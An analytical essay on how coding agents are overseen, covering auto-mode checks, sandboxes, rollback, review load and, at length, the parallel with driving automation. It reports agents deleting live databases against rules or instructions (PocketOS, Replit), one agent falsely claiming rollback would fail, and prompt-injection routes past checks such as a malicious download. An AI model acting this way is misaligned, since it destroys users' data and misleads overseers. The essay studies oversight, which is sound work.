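When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets permission requests again. Approving the next request turns auto mode back on. Claude Code originally ended unattended runs at the same thresholds because nobody was there to approve requests. Now, according to Anthropic's current documentation, the action does not run and the agent keeps working.

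Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. Most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted an agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode therefore reduces oversight that many developers value, as well as approval prompts that many ignore.

### What users did with permission requests

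Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. It had earlier put the figure at 93%. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are harmless.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that developers are inattentive. If 97% of requests are harmless, a developer who checks every request carefully will also approve 97%. Software, which doesn't tire, can approve an even higher share. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved.

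Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently examine some of what they are asked to approve. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language. But users also reject plans to ask for changes. The option reads "No, keep planning", and many people who choose it probably just want a better plan and have not noticed a danger.

Users' efforts to avoid the requests are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python. Such a rule allows almost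 everything, because an agent can write a Python program to do what a blocked command would have done.

These figures are evidence against the idea that buyers insist on control. Claude Code offered approval at no extra charge, and most users turned off at least part of it. Some had good reason, since Anthropic recommends bypassing permissions only inside an isolated environment, where an agent can do little damage. The 25% presumably includes such sessions.

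Companies seem to have been more reluctant than individuals to go without any check. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three customers that Anthropic chose to feature. One is Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Its engineers hated approving requests, but the company thought skipping approval was too dangerous. Before auto mode existed, the engineer Kai Zhou had started building his own substitute, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. This is the kind of demand for control that the controllability argument predicts, although Nuro wanted a check that took less of its engineers' time.

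Auto mode increased control for users who had silenced their approval requests. While it is on, it ignores rules that allow arbitrary code, so a model now checks commands that had been running without review. For developers who had been reading every request carefully, auto mode replaced their judgment with the model's.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They used a coding agent in a test environment, and partway through each session the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text had changed.

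The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's counts of where the testers and the check disagreed give the full breakdown.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

For a company that already uses the check, adding a person raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, about 5%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to spot as well.

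In the billing company example, each action carries $5 of expected harm and each 30-second review costs $0.75. A check that stops 89% of the harm leaves about $0.55 per action. A reviewer who catches 5% of the remaining harm prevents about $0.03 per action, so the review costs more than 25 times what it saves.

If all the risk lies in the five actions with outside effects, the check reduces the expected harm of each from $200 to about $22. A 30-second review costs $0.75 and prevents about $1.14 of the remaining harm, so it is barely worthwhile. A five-minute review costs $7.50, so to justify it the developer would have to catch about a third of what the check missed. The testers caught far less than that, but they did not spend five minutes reading a balance script.

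The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. In Manual mode, the billing developer answers 80 requests, and the most important ones (to run the balance script, email the customers and restart the service) come near the end. Part of the decline may reflect which testers reached 50 requests. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and testers who approve everything quickly may get through more requests.

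### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did better in it. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs. A developer who knows the name of her company's customer database might notice a command that deletes it, and she has more to lose than someone paid to complete a session. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than people normally are. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for real work.

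The choice of commands probably favoured the check, because a model with written rules against mass deletion and leaked passwords should be good at recognising clear examples of them. Anthropic's 52 real cases were harder, and the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had asked Claude to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

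A developer knows what she meant by her request, so she may be better than the check at this kind of judgment. Testers had little chance to show this in the experiment because the planted commands were dangerous regardless of the task. Anthropic collected the 52 cases partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people must have caught some of them. An independent test on ambiguous tasks also found that the check missed a larger share of harmful actions than Anthropic reported.

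Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number" and said that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the check is much better than quick approval at stopping obviously dangerous commands, which is less than the headline figures suggest.

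### Harm and output in real use

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also compared the two modes in actual use by examining sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

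These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and ten in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic's result may still reflect a real difference, but a random sample of all sessions would be much better evidence.

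Users also chose their mode, and some chose manual review because the work was risky. An engineer at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, told Vorwerck that he turns it off and verifies each call himself when a session touches live infrastructure. At Nuro, Zhou switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, so that he can read each review before it goes out. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm. They should also include more careful reviewers, who would make harm less likely.

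The benefit to buyers is easier to see. Anthropic says that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it complete about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Zhou described an agent that he started at 10 p.m. and that ran until 5 a.m., producing three pull requests.

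The 25% gain comes from comparing people who use auto mode with people who don't, and early adopters may have been more productive anyway. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software. But even if only part of the gain is real, it far outweighs the benefit of the reviews that auto mode replaces. With the full gain, a developer who completes four pull requests a week would complete a fifth, and would give up approvals that she mostly granted without reading.

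### OpenAI's version in Codex

OpenAI released a similar check, Auto-review, in April 2026, but Codex relies on a sandbox first. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default, and the operating system typically confines it to the project's files. The agent asks for approval when it needs to go outside those limits. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a separate reviewer agent, which considers what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning the agent gains no new powers.

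Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent completes 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three, so the user answers three requests instead of 720.

In the billing session, Codex would run the 35 tests in the sandbox without review, whereas Claude Code would send them to its check unless the developer had a rule for them. Codex would need approval to download a software package because its network access is off. Claude Code's check allows packages that the project already lists. Codex therefore relies less on a model's judgment for routine work, but that work runs without review.

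OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent went too far. This rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 89% because the two companies used different cases. OpenAI also published no human catch rate alongside that figure, so it doesn't show how much better the reviewer is than the person it replaces. OpenAI had noticed the same habits among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom had allowed every command that begins with "python".

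Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare how well the two products resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Trajectory Labs also ran the attacks without either company's check. They succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models. OpenAI's Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while Anthropic's check had very few such attacks to stop. The gap between the two products came mainly from the models, so the test provides little evidence about which company has the better check. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

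Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this, since the command fits the task and the check has not examined the program. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

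## Sandboxes, rollback and pull-request review in place of approval

An agent with no access to valuable data or dangerous tools, the arrangement Willison prefers, needs little supervision because it can do little harm. Programmers have long had ways to contain and reverse one another's mistakes, and companies now apply them to agents. The billing company can confine its agent to a sandbox, undo its mistakes with rollback, and review the finished work in a pull request before it reaches customers. These methods can replace most approvals, but they require preparation that approval doesn't.

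### How a sandbox limits the agent

Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to limit what the agent's commands can reach. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), these commands can read and write files in the project's folder but cannot change files elsewhere. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, which connects them to approved servers. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts, including each step inside the balance script.

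A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. If an attacker hijacks an agent that can reach any server, the agent can send out passwords from the developer's machine. If the hijacked agent can change any file, it can break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

Neither limit controls what the agent does on another company's server after logging in. Programs log in with a token, a long string of characters that works like a key. A company therefore has to give the agent tokens with narrow permissions and keep all others out of its reach. The billing agent's token, for example, might give access to the test database but not the live one.

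Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. But someone has to set the sandbox's limits before the work starts, which takes some knowledge of what the agent will need, and those limits can still allow harmful actions. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent tried to share a script by posting it on GitHub, where outsiders might have read it. Many programming projects need access to GitHub, so a network limit that allows the site might also allow the post.

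### Which actions a company can undo

Rollback works best on code, where developers save related changes as a commit, a labelled bundle that version-control software can reverse. Developers and agents can also work on separate branches, which are parallel copies of the code, so an agent's changes affect nobody else until someone merges them into the main branch.

A live database changes with every payment, and version control does not cover it. Companies protect it with snapshots, which copy its state at one moment, and with backups stored elsewhere. Restoring a snapshot undoes every later change, including those that had nothing to do with the agent. On Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds and runs software, a rollback also removes the user's own later edits, according to documentation quoted in The Stack (2025).

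Suppose the billing agent's script runs at 2 p.m. and the developer notices at 5 p.m. that it rounded every refund up. Restoring the 2 p.m. snapshot would correct the balances but also delete three hours of customers' payment records. If the script records each old balance before changing it, the company can reverse only the script's changes, but the developer has to ask for that before the script runs.

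| Action | How the company can undo it | What it may not get back |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Restore the earlier version | Changes that nobody had saved in a commit |
| Deleting a database | Restore a backup, or cancel a delayed deletion | Records newer than the backup |
| Paying an invoice | Ask the recipient to return the money | The money, if the recipient refuses |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient's trust, or anything confidential in the email |
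| Leaking a secret | Replace the password or token | Whatever an intruder took before the replacement |

The company can move an action up this table by building its systems differently. If the billing company holds outgoing emails for an hour and payments until the end of the day, someone can cancel a mistaken email or payment before it goes out.

### The PocketOS deletion

Railway, which hosts other companies' software, used a delay of this kind only for deletions made on its website. A customer who deleted a volume (the storage that holds a database) there could recover the data for 48 hours. When a program sent the same instruction through Railway's API, the interface for software, the deletion took effect at once.

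On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, whose software car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. The database was hosted on Railway. According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. When a login failed in a test environment, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the account.

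The deletion took nine seconds. It removed the live database and its backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

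Several layers of protection had failed or were missing. Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands, but nothing enforced them. The agent later listed the rules it had broken, and Crane published the list as a confession, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. A sandbox that blocked Railway's servers would have stopped the request, but a company that lets its agent update software on Railway would probably have approved those servers.

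Crane blamed Railway for offering no way to restrict a token's powers. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point. The narrower tokens he describes for scripts are limited to a workspace, project or environment, but Crane needed one that could only change web addresses.

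Approval might not have prevented the deletion either. The agent's command contained the word "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID, but nothing to show that the volume held live customer data. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and a developer asked to approve the command could have made the same guess.

Railway soon extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. According to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a thread on Railway's support site, the volume is frozen during that time and administrators receive an email with a link that restores it. The delay would help little without the email, because a company that lost a volume on Friday evening might not find out until Monday, after the window had closed.

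Railway had learned of the gap earlier. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and an employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), also on the support site, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway changed this only after Crane's post had spread widely, and Railway (2026) gave the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. The case therefore supports the controllability argument where failures are public and easy to trace, but less where one customer loses data quietly. PocketOS had also bought less control than it needed, since it relied on Railway's backups and had no recent copy elsewhere.

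Replit had a similar incident nine months earlier, in July 2025, when its agent deleted the live database of an entrepreneur, Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving rollback and developing a planning-only mode for the agent. Trying a restore is evidently more reliable than accepting an agent's claim that damage is permanent or harmless.

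### How a pull request replaces 200 requests

The billing agent works on a branch and then opens a pull request, which shows a description of the changes and every line that differs from the main code. Automated tests run on the proposed version. If they pass, a colleague reads the changes and either asks for corrections or merges them.

A pull request condenses the session. The 120 reads leave nothing to review, the 35 test runs become a list of passes and failures, and the 40 edits become one set of changes, even if the agent rewrote the same function six times. The pull request includes the text of the balance script, so the reviewer can find the rounding mistake, which a request to run the script would not have shown. The company can also require that nobody run the script, email customers or restart the service until the merge.

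Tests are weaker protection if the agent wrote them. An agent that mistakenly rounds refunds up will probably write a test that expects them to be rounded up. The reviewer then has to know how the company's refunds work and read closely enough to notice the mistake.

### Whether reviewers keep up

The best evidence on this comes from a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month to 44.3. The total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35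 changed lines to 61.

People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the target and 68% by the end, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives roughly the following numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
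| Reviewed by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by two thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Reviewers apparently gave about as much close attention each month as before, and the extra pull requests were approved without comment or went through without any human review. AI reviewers covered much of the difference, reviewing about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% at the end. Late in the period the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically.

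Quality did not visibly decline. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results could mean that the AI reviewers and tests were good enough, or that the old human reviews had rarely caught the kind of mistake that leads to a reversal. But a company only reverses changes it knows are defective, so the reversal rate would miss a security hole that nobody has noticed. The merge rate is even less informative, because the company had made the standard for merging easier to meet.

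On GitHub, where volunteers maintain many of the projects, agents' work often gets no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for fairly popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, AI alone reviewed about 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

That figure reflects the projects more than the agents. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of comments on people's work. Duma and colleagues counted remarks as short as "thanks" as human review, and could not count developers who read an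 agent's code without commenting.

When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take more of their time. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written code took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other code by the same author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, so the extra effort may take different forms in different places.

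Human work after the coding stage also limits what buyers gain from agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools raised the number of commits by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only about 30%. The 180% includes commits by agents that work alone on remote computers and cannot publish releases. Without those agents, the increase in commits was about 140%, still several times the increase in releases.

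Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily more of one makes up for a lack of the other, is 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, a stage's output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort. Doubling X while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of X would raise it by only 26%. Review is one of the human stages, along with testing, polishing and deciding what to release, and the study does not separate their effects.

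A company in this position can add reviewers or review less. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that companies should move resources to the late stages of development. The company that He and colleagues studied did add reviewers, but met most of the demand for review with AI. Some open-source projects instead set rules for AI-written contributions, usually requiring disclosure and a person who takes responsibility. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), such rules are associated with more disclosure and more extensive review.

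### When the substitutes give more control than approval

When an agent works on a copy, these substitutes are clearly better than asking for approval. A limit on file access blocks changes outside the project as reliably on the agent's 200th action as on its first, while Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Unlike a permission request, a snapshot protects against mistakes that nobody recognised in advance.

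Sandboxes, rollback and pull-request review give less control once an action leaves the company's systems. A backup can't recall an email or a leaked password, so a careful person who reads the email before it is sent protects the company better than any of the three. They also fail against small errors that go unnoticed for months. Suppose a billing repair overcharges a few customers by a dollar a month. The tests pass, the reviewer approves without comment, and by the time someone complains, the company can't roll back without losing six months of good records. An approver who read the commands one at a time would probably have missed the error too, but one who read the script might have caught it.

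Companies pay for access limits to keep out criminals, and they have similar reasons to pay for rollback. PocketOS got its data back from the off-site copies Railway kept in case its equipment failed. Human review is more exposed to cost-cutting because its cost grows with every pull request an agent opens. The company in He and colleagues' study could also cut review without changing the figures it tracked.

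### Outside software

Software has unusual advantages here because programmers already keep old versions, build test copies of their systems and write automated tests. A lawyer can give an agent a copy of a contract and compare versions afterwards, but she has to read it herself because she can't run a test that shows whether a clause will hold up in court.

Even so, most of what agents do outside software is probably reversible. A little over half of the actions that Anthropic sampled came from other fields, so even if all the irreversible ones (0.8% of the total) were in that half, they would make up only about 1.5% of it. A company can safely let an agent read records and draft replies, because the results are easy to discard.

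The remaining actions are often the ones the buyer is paying for. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, told Vorwerck that he set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. That works for an engineer who sends a few messages a day. But if an AI customer service agent drafts 300 replies a day, someone has to read and approve each one, with no automated tests to catch the bad ones first. At a minute each, that takes five hours.

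## Whether partial autonomy lasts in driving and in AI agents

Under partial autonomy, a machine does the work while a person watches and must be ready to take over. An employee who must approve 300 drafted replies a day works this way, though drivers have more experience of the arrangement than office workers do. Critics who call it unstable may be making either of two claims. The safety claim is that people stop watching a machine that nearly always works, and then fail when they have to take over. The market claim is that buyers abandon partial autonomy, either to do the work themselves or to get a machine that needs no supervision. If the market claim holds for AI agents, companies won't keep using supervised agents for long.

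### The levels of driving automation

The usual terms for driving automation come from the engineering standards body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, based on what the person and the system each have to do.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over at the system's limits |
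|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Person and system share it | Person | Person |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, in all conditions | System | System |

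In a chart for the public, SAE International (2021) tells Level 2 drivers to "constantly supervise" the system and to steer or brake whenever safety requires it. At Level 3 the driver may look away, but she must drive when the system signals her to take over. This is because, according to SAE International's 2018 edition of the standard, a Level 3 system can do all the driving in the conditions its designers chose but may not cope with a breakdown or with leaving those conditions. It might pull over by itself where the road has an empty shoulder and hand control back where there is none.

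Both levels require things that people do badly. A Level 2 driver has to keep watching the road even though she rarely needs to act. A Level 3 driver may be reading her email, and then has seconds to understand the traffic around her when she has to take over.

The levels describe the role the designers give the person, whatever she actually does. A driver who is meant to be supervising but stops watching the road is still the driver. The levels also apply to features, not whole cars, so one car may drive itself at Level 3 in motorway traffic jams and offer only cruise control on other roads.

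### What Google saw when it filmed its testers

In the autumn of 2012, Google asked employees from outside its self-driving team to try the technology on their commute. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, described the trial in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, and switched on the automation. They had promised in writing to pay attention at all times and knew a camera was filming them. One of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop.

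In 2017 Waymo showed reporters videos of testers napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 mph (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said it was hard for the testers to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". The company gave up on features that relied on a driver to step in and decided to build cars that needed no driver.

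The test had no comparison group, and people also use their phones in ordinary cars. Google had another reason for its decision, since a driverless car can carry people who cannot drive. Krafcik joined the company only in 2015, after the tests. But the conditions favoured attentive behaviour, so if employees on camera stopped watching within weeks, ordinary buyers will probably do no better.

The volunteers also liked the car. All of them said it made the commute less tiring, and one woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. The car let people relax, which made it both pleasant and dangerous.

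### How long drivers take to come back

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how quickly drivers respond when a Level 3 system asks them to take over. It defines takeover time as the interval between the system's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 takeover cases, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 79 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 575 metres in 19.79 seconds.

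A minority of drivers typically need far longer than the rest to take over from the car, so a warning period based on the average gives them too little time. Longer warnings help, but Liang and colleagues conclude that results get worse again when the warning is unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a request long before any danger is visible may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin, but researchers still have to test this idea.

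Drivers can respond to a takeover request seconds before they have the car under control. *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* describes an experiment in which a car drifted 1.5 metres sideways before it alerted the driver to take over. Drivers with nothing else to do had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but needed 4.2 seconds to reach a safe position. Drivers who had been watching videos needed 4.7 seconds, and those reading news needed 5.0.

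*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds in a simulator experiment with 30 drivers. Poor visibility and a shorter gap to the car ahead did not significantly change reaction time, but the shorter gap did affect how long drivers then took to bring the car under control. Liang and colleagues warn that times in simulators can differ substantially from times in real cars.

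These experiments probably make Level 2 look better than it is. Participants received a request to take over and knew they were in a driving study. A Level 2 system may send no request because it hasn't detected the problem, so the driver first has to spot it herself.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a crash in which a Tesla driver was supposed to be supervising the car. According to Just Auto, it found that the design let the driver rely too heavily on the automation, disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. One crash can't show how common such lapses are, but in this case written warnings failed to keep the driver watching, much as written rules failed to stop the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

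### Carmakers retreat from Level 3

Sales of Level 2 systems are growing at Tesla, which suggests that partial autonomy does not drive buyers away. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) handles city streets and motorways while the driver watches. According to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026), over 75% of the new cars that Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter of 2026 came with it, up from 55% a quarter earlier. Active subscriptions rose by 67% in a year to 1.75 million. The figures are Tesla's own, and a change in pricing may explain part of the rise. Tesla stopped selling the software for a single large payment in most markets this year, and a $99 monthly subscription is easier to try.

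Level 3 has done much worse. Mercedes-Benz had offered Drive Pilot since 2021, at up to 95 km/h on motorways, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). In the US it worked only below 40 mph and only in California and Nevada. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class for 2026. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in 2024 and replaced it with a different system in the updated 7 Series in spring 2026, and few customers missed it.

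| | BMW's Level 3 system | BMW's Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Price in Germany | €5,110 or €6,000, depending on the report | €1,450 (in the iX3) |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| What the driver may do | Read email, ready to take over | Take her hands off the wheel while watching the road |

BMW's Level 3 system also did not work in rain, in construction zones or below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG. BMW confirmed that too few customers wanted it for it to be profitable. It cost more partly because it needed expensive laser sensors. Mercedes told WardsAuto that turning its new Level 2 system into a Level 3 one would mainly require backups for steering, braking and power. At Level 3, legal responsibility moves from the driver to the maker's system while it drives, and US rules vary from state to state. A company that takes on that responsibility has good reason to limit the system to easy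 conditions, so buyers pay more for something they can rarely use.

Mercedes first said it would return with a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. By November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, preferred to skip to Level 4, which he expected some time after 2030, according to Head Topics' *Mercedes-Benz’s Level 3 Self-Driving Ambitions Were ‘Early,’ CTO Says*. Until then Mercedes will sell supervised systems, including hands-free driving on approved US highways at up to 85 mph, expected next spring according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (2026). Hyundai will likewise launch supervised systems for highways and cities in 2028, and it gave no date for Level 3, KSL reported in *Hyundai Motor to roll out in-house driver-assist system in 2029*.

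General Motors disagrees and plans to sell an "eyes-off" system, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extending it to its best-selling large SUVs and pickups, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). GM has not said when the wider launch will happen.

### Driverless taxis and their remote helpers

Driverless taxis have grown in the meantime. Waymo has carried paying passengers in 13 metropolitan areas since 1 September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). State data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger, so its popularity with riders does not establish that the service is profitable.

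Tesla is far behind Waymo in driverless miles. Its taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety drivers in the cars, and Tesla has since removed them from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) put Tesla's total at one million unsupervised miles in early September, against more than 200 million for Waymo. By the end of that month, Tesla had reached nearly two million. Mundo Now's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports that Tesla's authorised driverless fleet in Texas has 362 Model Y cars and 449 Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals.

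In July 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised that some private customers would be able to use their cars unsupervised by the end of that year, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026). The company now hopes to allow this in the second quarter of 2027. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), owners will first have to add their cars to Tesla's taxi network, and the cars will drive unsupervised only in that network's zones.

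Driverless taxis still use human help. Waymo's cars can send remote staff a request for advice in unusual situations, such as a blocked street, but still drive themselves. SAE International's standard also allows a remote driver to operate a Level 4 vehicle for a short time after a failure. Neither helper has the job of a Level 2 driver, because a Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without anyone's help, so a slow response from the helper delays the passengers.

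Passengers in these taxis don't steer, but they keep some control. In 2017 Waymo's minivans had one button to start the ride and another to make the car pull over. The company decides where its cars may drive, and it can change or withdraw them. Riders evidently accept a car that nobody inside supervises if they can choose the destination and stop the car. This fits the controllability argument better than the market for supervised cars does.

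### Which claim the sales support

Tesla's sales are evidence against the market claim, since a growing number of buyers are choosing supervised driving. Most Mercedes and BMW customers who were offered systems that let them look away from the road declined them, and both companies moved down a level of automation.

But buyers have not yet had a fair choice, because neither company sold a system that let the driver look away at normal motorway speeds. Customers were comparing a limited product with a cheaper one that did more. GM's eyes-off cars and Tesla's plans for 2027 should provide a better test. If buyers abandon supervised driving as soon as they can get an unsupervised car at a similar price, Level 2 will have been a long but temporary stage on the way to full autonomy.

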